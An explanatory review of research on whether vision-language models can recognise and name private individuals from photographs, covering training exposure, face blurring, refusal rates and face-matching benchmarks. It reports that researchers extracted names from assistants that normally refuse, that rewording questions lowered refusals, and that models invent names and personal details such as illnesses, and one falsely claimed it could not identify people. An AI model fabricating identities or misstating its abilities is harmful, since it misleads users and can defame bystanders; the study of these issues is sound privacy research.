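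The 52.5% is not an accuracy rate, since at least nine of any ten names must be wrong. When Webster and Furon used CLIP to choose among only the suggested names, without the 10,000 extra names, precision was very low. The models had fabricated so many plausible names that CLIP could not distinguish the real matches. A user with only the assistant's list is even worse off. The second column is closer to the number of people a user could identify with confidence, but that result required a separate model to check the answers.

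The researchers also found some names without using an assistant that could recognise the person's face. They had a language model write captions for 50 photographs of a person, scored the captions with CLIP, and adjusted the language model towards the captions that scored best. This produced the right name for 9% to 13% of the people. The captions usually included the right profession first. Early captions for the politician John Kerry, for instance, named other American politicians. CLIP's partial recognition of a face can evidently indicate the person's field before it identifies the person, or without ever identifying them.

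### Blurring faces before training

Blurring faces in training pictures reduces exposure without deleting the pictures. DataComp, a public collection with more than a billion image-text pairs, blurs faces to protect privacy, but CLIP models trained on it could still name people. Webster and Furon compared two models of the same design at 95% precision. The one trained on unblurred pictures yielded about 39% of the names, and the one trained on DataComp yielded about 30%. The two collections differ in other ways, so the drop may not be due to the blurring.

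To find out what the models were using, the researchers changed the test photographs, which were already cropped loosely around the head and so contained hardly any scenery. They made one version cropped to the face alone and another that kept the whole photograph but blurred the face heavily.

| Model | Original photograph | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unblurred faces | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
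| Trained on blurred faces, larger model | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Trained on blurred faces, smaller model | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

The model trained on unblurred pictures kept more than half its success when it was shown only the face, which agrees with the evidence from converted face recognition embeddings. The larger model trained on blurred faces lost nearly all its success, apparently because it had learnt to combine what remained of the face with hair, head shape and other surrounding details. The smaller model doesn't fit this pattern, but its success rate is so low that it is hard to draw conclusions from it.

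Heavy blurring of the test photograph stopped all three models. The open assistants that still named celebrities behind a coarse mosaic had an easier task, because they did not have to be right 95% of the time. Webster and Furon conclude that DataComp's blurring was probably too weak. Stronger blurring during training might work better, but they did not train a model to test this.

### Using celebrities to set an upper limit

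Researchers have mostly avoided testing recognition of private individuals, for good reasons, so they have to infer it from results on celebrities. MERLOT Reserve, a 2022 paper on a model that learnt from YouTube videos with their sound and subtitles, tested the model on 100 samples from each of 120 celebrities and gave it a list of the 120 names. The paper argued that if the model struggled to pick a celebrity from so short a list, it would struggle far more to pick a random person from a far longer one.

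The model chose the right name for 10.7% of the pictures, against 0.8% by chance. When given the person's voice instead, it scored 10.8%. CLIP reached 86.0% on the pictures. The developers' explanation was that their model received a name only when somebody in a video spoke it, whereas the web pages behind CLIP's data often put a celebrity's name right next to the picture. A person can be on screen for hours without being named, so hours of video may add few examples that pair the face with a name.

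The reasoning is sound as long as the model does badly on celebrities. Even then, the average hides large differences between celebrities. MERLOT Reserve reliably recognised a few very famous people, such as Oprah Winfrey and LeBron James, and almost nobody else. If a model does well on celebrities, the method gives no useful limit. CLIP scored 86.0%, and it could recognise many private individuals or none. Current assistants are probably like CLIP in this respect, since developers also train them on captioned pictures.

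### Evidence from image generators

Image generators draw a face when given a name, which is the reverse of naming a face. They often learn from the same collections of captioned pictures as vision-language models, so they offer indirect evidence about how the number of pictures affects recognition. The evidence is indirect because drawing a recognisable likeness probably takes more detailed knowledge than picking a name from a list.

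In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and portraits of 1,269 people with pages on English Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure. They asked four generators for pictures of each person and used face recognition software to compare the results with the real portrait. The likeness improved with fame, which they measured by the logarithm of page views. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in likeness that fame accounted for, about 13% to 28%.

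Several things could explain why the link is weak. Page views measure a person's visibility rather than a model's exposure to them, and someone many readers look up may have few captioned pictures. Likeness scores are also noisy, and the generators differed from one another. For the actress Casey Wilson, models of the SDXL family produced a fair likeness, while models of the Flux family drew a generic woman. Her fame was the same in both cases, so what the developers did with the data must have mattered. Users have speculated that Flux's developers rewrote captions or removed names, which would reduce exposure without removing any photographs.

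Alper and colleagues compared pictures generated from each real name with pictures generated from a similar invented name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster". For the least famous tenth of the people, the researchers could not tell from the pictures which name was real. Those people all have a Wikipedia page, so having one does not guarantee that a generator has learnt the person's face.

In an older study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find how many training pictures of a person an image generator needs before it can produce a likeness. They studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data were public. For each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated how many training pictures showed the person, generated 1,000 new pictures, and measured how closely these resembled the person. They then ordered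 the people by number of training pictures and used a program to look for the point at which the average likeness changed abruptly.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

They call this number the imitation threshold. If it applied to recognition, it would be good news for the regional actor, who is far below it. But the method assumes that likeness jumps at some point, and a program of this kind can find a jump even in data that rise steadily. The researchers say that their results showed a large jump, and 15 human judges who rated pictures of 40 celebrities agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases. However, the program could find more than one change point, and the researchers took the first as the threshold.

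Verma and colleagues investigated some exceptions to the threshold, which are more useful than the threshold itself. The model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although she appeared to have only 172 pictures. The data contained another 12,177 under the earlier spelling "Thandie Newton". The model drew Cacee Cobb badly despite her 706 pictures, but she was alone in only six of them. The politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as the celebrities, which the researchers think explains the politicians' lower threshold.

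They also found that only about 60% of the pictures whose caption mentioned a person or artistic style actually showed it. This makes every count based on captions alone less reliable, including those of Hintersdorf and colleagues. Guido Cantz's two captions may have come with two pictures of him, one, or none, and the search may have missed other pictures captioned with a different form of his name.

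### A gradual rise, and what it does to the first premise

The evidence suggests that recognition improves gradually with more pictures. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of LFW pictures, and Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the rise in their own results as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of pictures adds about the same amount. Only the work on imitation found a sharp threshold, but it studied a different ability and used a method designed to find a threshold.

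These are all averages over groups, though, and they could rise gradually even if each person goes from unrecognised to recognised at a specific number of pictures. Suppose the minimum numbers of pictures needed to recognise ten people are 1, 1, 3, 8, 20, 40, 90, 150, 300 and 700. With one picture of each person, the model recognises two of the ten. With ten pictures each it recognises four, with a hundred seven, and with a thousand all ten.

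Nobody has measured such personal minimums. Doing so would mean repeatedly training a large model with different numbers of pictures of the same person, which Verma and colleagues estimate would cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures. The exceptions they found suggest why the minimum might differ between people. A model should learn more from a clear solo portrait with the name beneath it than from a crowded party picture. A name spelt in two ways may divide the exposure, and copies of one picture on several sites may increase it. The model matters too, since the recognition rate of the largest one in the LAION-400M experiment was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the smallest.

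"Often enough" in the argument therefore cannot be one number for everybody. In the controlled experiment, once was enough for at least some people under favourable conditions. If once is enough, Premise 1 is still true, but it means little more than that a model cannot learn a link it was never shown. It would protect only the person with no photograph online. Premise 2 would be false for the teacher if the training data included her school's staff page, where her face and name appear together once.

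The 24.9% from that experiment is not an estimate of her risk. A large assistant is trained on her portrait among hundreds of millions of others or more, and probably sees it far fewer than 50 times. A user who photographs her at a bus stop has one picture and no list of 1,000 names that includes hers. Each of these differences should lower the chance of recognition, and together they could bring it close to zero. But her portrait is the kind of picture models learn most from, and today's assistants are much larger than the small models in the experiment. The regional actor is at greater risk, because the same small models recognised about two in three people who had ten pictures each in the training data.

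It therefore makes more sense to treat premise 1 as a claim about odds. A model is less likely to name somebody the fewer captioned pictures of that person it has learnt from, and with none it can only guess. Measuring how low the odds are for people like the teacher requires tests on ordinary people rather than celebrities.

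## What models say about people who are not famous

According to premise 2, private individuals' faces and names did not occur together often enough in the training data. Most of that data is secret, so outsiders have to test this by showing a model a photograph of a private individual and asking for the name. But the reply depends both on what the model learnt about the person and on how the developer trained it to answer such questions, and outsiders can rarely separate the two influences from a single reply.

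### Four outcomes that look like two

If a user uploads a photograph of the teacher and asks who she is, a model may reply with a name or without one, whether or not it has learnt to link her face with her name.

| | The reply gives a name | The reply gives no name |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learnt the link | It names her correctly | It refuses |
| The model has not learnt the link | It fabricates a name | It admits that it does not know |

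The right-hand column causes most of the confusion. A model trained to refuse every request of this kind will refuse in both rows. The wording of the reply is little help, because "I can't identify this person" may describe a rule or a lack of knowledge. Amazon's documentation mixes the two. According to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, the company's Nova models "do not support the capability" to name people in pictures and "will refuse" to do so. The first phrase suggests that the models can't name anyone, while the second could be true of a model that has learnt thousands of faces.

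A refusal is therefore no evidence of inability, as Webster and Furon showed when they got names out of assistants that normally refuse.

The left-hand column is easier to sort out, but only if the tester knows who the person is. Anyone can check a name given for a celebrity, but checking one given for a private individual requires a photograph with a reliable name attached.

To separate the four outcomes, a tester should also ask the same model the same question about somebody very famous, in a similar kind of picture. If the model won't name a head of state, we learn nothing when it doesn't name the teacher. The tester should also include faces the model cannot have learnt, such as computer-generated ones, because any name it gives for those is a fabrication. Finally, the tester needs the private people's real names to identify wrong answers.

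Suppose a model gives names for 90 of 100 celebrities, 12 of 100 teachers and 11 of 100 computer-generated faces. It names teachers about as often as faces that belong to nobody, so the 12 names alone don't show that it recognises any teachers. If all 12 are wrong, the model has probably learnt nothing about these teachers and invents a name for about one stranger in nine. If four are right, it has almost certainly recognised some of the teachers, because an invented full name is very rarely correct.

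### Six models and one ordinary face

In July 2025 Max Woolf, who was building a program to label pictures by their content, ran an informal test that included some of these comparisons. He gave six models four pictures and asked them to name every notable person from left to right. The first picture showed Barack Obama, and the second showed Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan. The third was a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, which the studio released in April 2025, after the training data of models such as Gemini ended. The fourth was a photograph of Woolf himself.

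| Model | Obama | Chan and Zuckerberg | Four actors on the poster | Woolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Named | Both named | All four named | "No notable people" |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Named | Both named | Characters' names only | "No notable people" |
| Llama 4 Scout | Named | Both named, in the wrong order | Wrong names | "No notable people" |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Named | Zuckerberg named, Chan misnamed | Wrong names | Said it could not identify people |
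| GPT-4.1 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described, not named | Declined | Declined | Described, not named |

No model named Woolf or gave him someone else's name. He had used the photograph as his social media profile picture since 2018, and it appears in Google Images results for his name. A face search would easily find it, and he probably has more captioned pictures online than our teacher.

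The result is most informative for the four models that named Obama, because they evidently do not refuse every request to name someone. The wording of a refusal can also be unreliable. Mistral's reply about Woolf was that it could not identify people in images, although it had identified Obama from another image.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 at first named nobody, so their failure to name Woolf was no evidence of whether they could recognize him. Under different instructions, both later named the celebrities but still not Woolf, which makes it much more likely that they could not.

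Mistral took Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former executive at Zuckerberg's company, who looks nothing like her but often appears in photographs with him. For the film poster, Llama and Mistral mostly listed actors from earlier Fantastic Four films. In both cases the models seem to have used the other people in the image or the setting to produce a plausible name. They could misname a private individual standing next to a celebrity in the same way. Context may also have helped Gemini name the poster's actors correctly, because the studio had announced the cast a year earlier and the model could have learnt their names from the news, though it still had to put them in the right order.

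The test is weak evidence for premise 2. It includes only one private person, Woolf himself. If a model could name one in ten people with his exposure, a test of one such person would miss that ability nine times out of ten. Woolf also asked only for "notable" people, so a model could have linked his face with his name but left him out as not notable enough. All six models now have successors.

### Two hundred faces at four levels of visibility

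Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) tested many more faces in *PII-VisBench* (PII stands for personally identifiable information). They collected pictures of 200 people, 50 at each of four levels of visibility, and asked 18 open models 20 questions about each person, including their name, age, address and medical condition. Each model answered every question three times. The models had between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models behind most commercial assistants.

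The high-visibility group contains internationally known celebrities, and the medium group contains people such as regional celebrities and academics. The researchers separated these two groups by the number of Google results for each person's name. For the low group, they took photographs of real people from research collections and kept only those for which Google Lens, a reverse image search, found few or no matches. The fourth group consists of synthetic faces from an image generator called StyleGAN.

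Software sorted the replies into refusals and other answers, and a classifier then flagged the other answers that contained personal information. The researchers call the flagged share the conditional disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = flagged answers / answers that are not refusals × 100

They also checked 53 replies to the name question by hand in each group.

| Visibility | Disclosure rate, all questions | Refusals when asked for the name | Correct names among 53 replies |
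|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.10% | 47.0% | 5 |
| Medium | 8.86% | 52.4% | 2 |
| Low | 5.34% | 76.3% | 0 |
| Synthetic faces | 6.46% | 58.4% | 0 |

The classifier looks for personal information in the reply, whether or not the information is true, so an invented address counts the same as a real one. The disclosure rates therefore do not measure correct identification.

The synthetic faces belong to nobody, so no training data can contain names or addresses for them, and a model that supplies such details must be making them up. The models still gave "personal information" in 6.46% of their answers about these faces, which is a rough background rate of fabrication. The rate for real people with low visibility was lower, at 5.34%, so the flagged answers are no evidence that the models had learnt anything about these people.

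The rates for the high and medium groups are about 2.5 percentage points above the background. The hand check found a few correct names in both groups, so some of this excess probably comes from real knowledge. But the excess is a poor measure of knowledge, because a model might also invent details more readily for somebody who looks like a film star.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. One version of LLaVA-1.5 had a disclosure rate of 26.1% for celebrities and 25.9% for synthetic faces, so it made up personal details about people who do not exist about as often as it gave details about celebrities. SmolVLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, had rates of 10.3% and 0.2%. It mostly gave personal details about faces it could have learnt, although some of those details may be wrong too.

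### Why no correct names for obscure people proves little

The hand check found no correct names for people with low visibility, but this gives little support to premise 2, because nobody could have confirmed a correct name if a model had given one. Shahariar and colleagues had no names for these people and had selected them because searching with the picture did not identify them.

The sample was also small. Even if the researchers had known every name, zero correct answers in 53 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 5%. The 53 replies appear to include refusals, which would help explain why the models named so few of the celebrities.

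The teacher also doesn't resemble either of the middle groups. Some people in the medium group had several million search results for their names, while she has one captioned portrait. Google Lens might well have found that portrait, which would have kept her out of the low group. Many people with between one and a few dozen captioned pictures would fall between the two groups. Premise 2 is most uncertain for them, because a few captions were enough for some people in the tests by Hintersdorf and colleagues.

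The people in the low group are closer to the person with no photograph online. Shahariar and colleagues note that these people's pictures may still be in collections such as LAION, but a model cannot learn who someone is from pictures without names.

### Reading the refusals

The refusal rates provide some better evidence, but they may combine two of the four outcomes, refusing to name a person and admitting to not knowing who the person is. The researchers' software treated phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable" as signs of a refusal, so it could have counted an honest "I am unable to tell who this is" as one.

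Comparing refusals across questions helps show whether the models were more protective of obscure people or could not identify them. Greater protectiveness should have raised refusals whatever the question was, whereas failure to identify the person should have raised them mostly for questions that nobody could answer without knowing who the person is.

| Question | Refusals, high visibility | Refusals, low visibility | Refusals, synthetic faces |
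|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 47.0% | 76.3% | 58.4% |
| Date of birth | 58.6% | 79.0% | 69.1% |
| Mother's maiden name | 60.2% | 82.2% | 74.9% |
| Age | 49.5% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Gender | 12.6% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Eye colour | 33.2% | 20.2% | 21.4% |

The results fit the second explanation better. From high-visibility to low-visibility people, refusals rose by 20 to 29 percentage points for name, date of birth and mother's maiden name. They rose by only three or four points for age and gender, which a model can estimate from the picture, and fell by 13 points for eye colour. However, refusals to state race rose by about nine points, so caution may play some part. Still, many of the recorded refusals about obscure people probably mean that the model had no answer. This indirectly supports premise 2 and, unlike the hand check, does not depend on knowing anybody's name.

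Results for individual models show the same pattern. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, declined to name 59% of the celebrities, 98% of the real people with low visibility and 99% of the synthetic faces. Llama 3.2 declined to name any face in all four groups, so its results don't show what it had learnt.

Some models declined to name people much less often. The smallest Qwen3 model in the test declined for only 3% of the synthetic faces, compared with 50% of the real people with low visibility. Its other replies did not necessarily contain a name, because a model can also respond by describing the person. Shahariar and colleagues suggest that a face with no trace in the training data may not trigger the model's usual caution. The difference may also come from the pictures, since the researchers modelled the synthetic faces on one collection and took about half of the low-visibility photographs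 from another. Across all models and questions, the difference in refusals between synthetic faces and low-visibility people was not statistically significant.

When the researchers asked the models to "identify the individual shown in the picture" instead of asking for the person's name, refusals for the low group fell from 76.3% to 58.9%. The models had the same weights both times, so the drop cannot have come from added information about these people. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on how the tester phrases the question.

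### What OpenAI measured in 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's ability to identify private individuals with pictures of its own employees, so it could tell when the model gave a wrong name. For public figures, it used two public collections of celebrity photographs and a set of photographs of members of the US Congress. OpenAI reported that after refusal training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

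These figures show that the refusal training worked in OpenAI's own tests, but not what the model had learnt. Guessing among the test's five options would have given about 20%, so 0% accuracy is hard to explain unless the model declined to choose. The single figure also does not separate out celebrities, whom the model could certainly recognise in some cases.

The system card includes a chart of how well the model identified people from a single picture, but its caption mentions only prominent celebrities and politicians. For private individuals, the closest thing to a published result is Agarwal's remark that the model did not recognise Sam Altman's colleagues. OpenAI had the right people to test premise 2 but did not publish the numbers that would have settled it.

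Later commercial models also refuse at different rates. *MultiPriv* (2025), a set of privacy tests, found consistently high refusal rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5, especially on tasks that involved re-identifying a person. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates. The difference may come entirely from how the companies trained their models to respond, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 had learnt fewer faces than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

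### What developers tell users

In 2023, OpenAI left open whether future models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special consideration. The 2026 version of its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, written for ordinary users, does not settle either question. It lists ten limitations, including poor performance on medical scans, rotated text and counting objects, but none concerns naming people. A user who gets no name from ChatGPT therefore cannot learn from the list whether ChatGPT is following a rule or does not know who the person is.

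OpenAI's *Usage policies* (October 2025 version) prohibit facial recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as naming passers-by from a live camera. They also forbid users to compromise other people's privacy, for example by compiling or distributing private information without permission. Asking about a single saved photograph falls outside the first two bans, but whether it breaks the broader privacy rule would presumably depend on what the user wants the name for.

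Anthropic was more direct. Its developer documentation stated in a 2025 version that Claude "cannot be used to identify" people in images and "will refuse to do so". In Woolf's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused at first but later named Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan. The word "cannot" therefore described what Anthropic allowed rather than what the model had learnt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named the same three people on the first attempt, so companies with similar technology have made different choices about public figures.

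A refusal rule gives a private individual some protection, but it has no bearing on premise 2. Developers can loosen the rule in a product's next version, which may then name the teacher if the model has learnt to link her face with her name, or may otherwise only fabricate more names.

### When the name is wrong

For private individuals, an invented name is probably a more common danger than a correct one. Nobody has measured how often current assistants produce either, but suppose an assistant recognises one private person in 200 and invents a name for one in 20 of the others. Out of 1,000 people, it would name five correctly and about 50 wrongly, so any name it gave would have about a 9% chance of being right.

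The mistake is also hard for the user to notice. When an assistant misnames a celebrity, the user can usually catch the error by quickly looking at pictures of the named person. A private individual may have no pictures online to compare, and the model gives no source page to check.

The tone of an answer also gives little sign that it may be wrong. OpenAI reported that blind and partially sighted people who tested GPT-4V complained of basic errors, which the model sometimes made with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". The company also cited research in which people were more likely to believe a statement, true or false, when they saw it next to a picture, and a name under a photograph is such a statement.

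A wrong name can harm two people. Suppose someone photographs a man who has just scratched a parked car and asks an assistant who he is, and the assistant wrongly answers "Daniel Marsh". If a Daniel Marsh lives in the same town, he may receive angry messages about the car or see his name posted next to a stranger's face. If he has a criminal record, people may attribute it to the man in the photograph.

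The danger grows when a model adds personal details to a name. In one example from Shahariar and colleagues, a version of LLaVA-1.5 described a computer-generated man as having been diagnosed with prostate cancer. The researchers argue that assigning a medical condition or a political view to somebody can be defamatory even when the model has made it up. For synthetic faces, the models produced a properly formatted phone number in about 2% of the requests for one, and a properly formatted email address in about 3%. Some of those numbers and addresses may belong to real people.

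## Comparing photographs of a person the model does not know

A model that has never learnt the teacher's name may still be able to tell that two photographs show the same woman. Verification only requires judging whether two pictures differ because of age, light and pose or because they show different people. A system can learn this general skill from some people and apply it to others. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested AdaFace, a dedicated face recognition model, on photographs of 50,000 people, none of whom were in its training data. It recognised 99.3% of the pairs that showed the same person, while wrongly accepting only one in 10,000 of the pairs that showed different people.

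A face recogniser can learn to compare photographs of real people by training on synthetic faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) includes one such recogniser, which correctly judged whether two real photographs showed the same person in 92.8% of pairs.

### A gallery of one

Suppose a user photographs a woman at a bus stop and thinks she may be Anna Berg, who teaches at the local school. The user uploads the photo with Berg's portrait from the school's staff page and asks an assistant whether both show the same woman. The assistant only has to do verification, but the portrait has a name under it, so a correct "yes" identifies her, as would a match in a gallery containing only that portrait.

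Premises 1 and 2 don't rule out identification here, because the user supplies the name. The model's weights need not contain it, and the assistant doesn't need a search tool. Even a person with no photograph online is at risk if the user has a labelled picture from a private source, such as a wedding album. The argument therefore covers only users who supply a single photograph.

The user still has to find a portrait of the right person, which usually requires a guess at who the stranger is. Without a guess, the user would have to supply portraits of many candidates, unless the assistant can fetch them itself, and each extra candidate adds another chance of a false match.

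### Open models and dedicated recognisers

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave 27 open models two photographs at a time and asked whether they showed the same person, yes or no. Each test had 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, had the highest average over the first six tests in the table.

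| Test | Main difficulty | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Everyday variation | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP, two frontal views | Little change of angle | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| CFP, frontal and profile | Change of angle | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| CPLFW | Large change of pose | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| CALFW | Change of age | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB | Age gap of 30 years | 66.0% | 98.3% |
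| Average of these six | | 81.1% | 97.3% |
| RFW | Four ethnic groups | 67.8% | 98.4% |

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.3% on LFW, which has the easiest pairs. That is about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, compared with about ten for the specialised recogniser. When the photographs were taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B did only moderately better than guessing. Most other models did worse, and nine of the 27 averaged within one percentage point of 50%. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3% with 32 billion parameters and 76.6% with 7 billion.

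The specialised recogniser's score on RFW may overstate its accuracy, because it was trained on a collection of celebrity photographs that also supplied the pictures for RFW. The recogniser trained on synthetic faces did not have this advantage and still scored 83.4% on RFW, compared with 69.5% for Valley2, the best open model on that test.

People also find unfamiliar faces hard to match. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer is wrong 10% to 30% of the time, though some people are almost perfect. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that untrained people scored 89.9% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses good pictures, and 66% on the Kent test, where pose, lighting and expression vary. These tests used different photographs from those in the table, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a user comparing one snapshot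 with a staff portrait may do about as well by eye as by asking an open model.

### Mistakes over many comparisons

A user who knows only that the woman works at the school might compare the snapshot with the portraits of all 40 staff. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel do not report how the mistakes divide between pairs of the same person and pairs of different people. If they divide evenly, the averages in the table mean that Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly accepts about 19% of pairs of different people, and the specialised recogniser about 3%. Qwen2-VL-7B would then match the snapshot with about seven of the woman's 39 colleagues, and the specialised recogniser with about one.

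The operator of a dedicated system can reduce false matches further by raising its threshold, but a model that answers yes or no has no threshold. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tried to create one by asking nine open models how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that two faces belonged to the same person. One model used only two scores, and several others used too few to reach a false match rate of 0.1% at any threshold. At that rate, the best model recognised only 26% of the same-person comparisons on IJB-C, a collection with several pictures of most people.

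An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) compared two dedicated face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. FaceNet did better on a common measure that averages over all thresholds, but ArcFace recognised more of the true pairs when the false match rate was capped at one in 1,000.

General models fall furthest behind face recognition models when few false matches are allowed. Sony and colleagues compared the embeddings from the models' vision encoders directly, without using written answers. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, AdaFace recognised 99.3% of the true pairs in a set of 50,000 people, while the best general encoder, from BLIP-2, recognised 50.2% and a CLIP encoder recognised 30.9%. Even that false match rate would be far too high for a face search engine that compares each new face with millions of others.

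### Matching by name

Some of the people in these tests are famous, so a model might match two photographs by recognising the same celebrity in both, which would not help it match photographs of the teacher. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* by comparing how well models match faces they can and cannot name.

Each model received a reference face and a second image containing four faces, one of which belonged to the same person, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The known faces were celebrities whom the model had correctly named in at least one of four pictures, and the unknown faces came from a collection of synthetic people. An image generator produced all the test pictures, including those of the celebrities, from one example image of each person.

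The researchers also used a method they call probing to test what the models had encoded about the faces, regardless of the models' answers. They took the language model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) for each face and chose the option whose activations were most similar to those of the reference face.

| Model | Known faces, answer | Unknown faces, answer | Known faces, probe | Unknown faces, probe |
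|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 84.2% | 56.9% | 93.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Every model did better with faces it could name. Shahgir and colleagues think that a model turns images into words wherever it can and then compares the words. If it names both the reference face and option C "Jackie Chan", it can answer without comparing their features. For an unknown face, it has only rough descriptions, which may fit several options.

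Traces of such names appeared inside the models. A technique called the logit lens translates a model's intermediate numbers into the word they most resemble. For a picture of the singer Jungkook, it produced unrelated words from the early layers of Gemma 3 12B, "Jungkook" from a later layer, and "BTS", the name of his group, from the last ones. Across the test, known faces produced more distinct sets of words than unknown ones.

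The probe results support only part of this explanation. If a missing name were the main obstacle, the models should have enough information to match unknown faces but fail to use it in their answers. The results for Qwen3-VL 2B fit this: its probe beat its best written answers by 30 percentage points for unknown faces and 20 for known ones. In the 8B model, the probe's advantage was almost the same for both groups, at 8.4 and 7.6 points. Its probe was also about 19 points less accurate for unknown faces than for known ones, a gap as large as the one in its written answers. Most of the larger model's difficulty with unknown faces therefore seems to arise before it writes anything, perhaps because training on captioned pictures had already taught it to tell those celebrities apart.

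Each model was also tested on only eight to eleven celebrities it recognised, and everyone pictured was an East Asian man. The researchers used a single group so that sex and ethnicity would not give away the answer, and chose East Asian men because the models recognised celebrities from that group most consistently. The image generator may have learned the celebrities' faces in training and drawn them more consistently than the strangers' faces, which would make the celebrities easier to match.

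LLaVA-1.5 offers separate evidence that a model can hold information about a face without using it. In the yes-or-no test on LFW, the 7-billion-parameter version scored exactly 50%, which is chance. Yet when Sony and colleagues compared tightly cropped LFW faces using embeddings from LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, they recognised 63% of the same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

### Who and what the pictures show

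Error rates differ between ethnic groups, but which group has the highest rate depends on the test. Öztürk and colleagues report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of pairs. On RFW, all eight models with usable results did worst on African faces. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate of them, had an equal error rate of 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian ones. On IJB-C, five of the eight models did worst on white faces.

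Results also depend on how the model is asked. When Qwen2-VL-7B answered yes or no on RFW, it was most accurate for white people, at 76.7%, and least accurate for African people, at 60.4%. When it gave scores instead and the researchers set a separate threshold for each group, it did best on Asian faces. Differences between men and women on IJB-C were generally smaller than those between ethnic groups.

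More pictures of a person probably help a great deal. FaceLLM-8B's overall equal error rate was 5.1% on IJB-C and 29.5% on RFW. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to IJB-C having more pictures per person, since they averaged the scores over all pairs of pictures. A user with one snapshot and one staff portrait has only one pair to compare.

Hair and surroundings can also help. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop around LFW faces to include ears, hair and shoulders, one CLIP-type encoder recognised 82% of true pairs, up from 65%. These clues are less reliable when someone has changed their hairstyle or colleagues dress alike.

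Pictures from night-vision cameras are harder to compare with ordinary portraits. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) tested how well open models match colour photographs with pictures from other kinds of camera. Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.9% for near-infrared pictures (which resemble grey photographs), 12.1% for short-wave infrared and 28.8% for thermal images. A dedicated system adapted to such pictures had rates of 0%, 0.2% and 5.8%.

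Qwen3-VL-8B's equal error rate of 2.9% on near-infrared images was close to the dedicated system's, and it had the same rate on a second near-infrared collection. At a stricter setting, with a false match rate of 1%, it recognised 85.7% of the true pairs in the first collection but only 35.1% in the second. Showing the model one matching pair and one non-matching pair as examples did not help overall. It raised the equal error rate for near-infrared images to 8.8% and left the rate for thermal images unchanged.

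### Whether training closes the gap

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) made FaceLLM by giving the open model InternVL3 extra training on faces. They had ChatGPT write answers to questions about 10,954 face photographs, covering features such as expression, skin texture and face shape. They then trained the language part of InternVL3 on the answers and left its vision encoder unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on a set of multiple-choice face recognition questions barely changed, from 62.0% to 62.5%. Its average in the yes-or-no tests rose from 72.1% to 74.0%.

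This is unsurprising, since the training taught FaceLLM to describe faces, whereas dedicated recognisers learn to tell when different pictures show the same person. FaceLLM did have the lowest error rates in the study by Öztürk and colleagues, but they did not test the original InternVL3, so the extra training may not be the reason.

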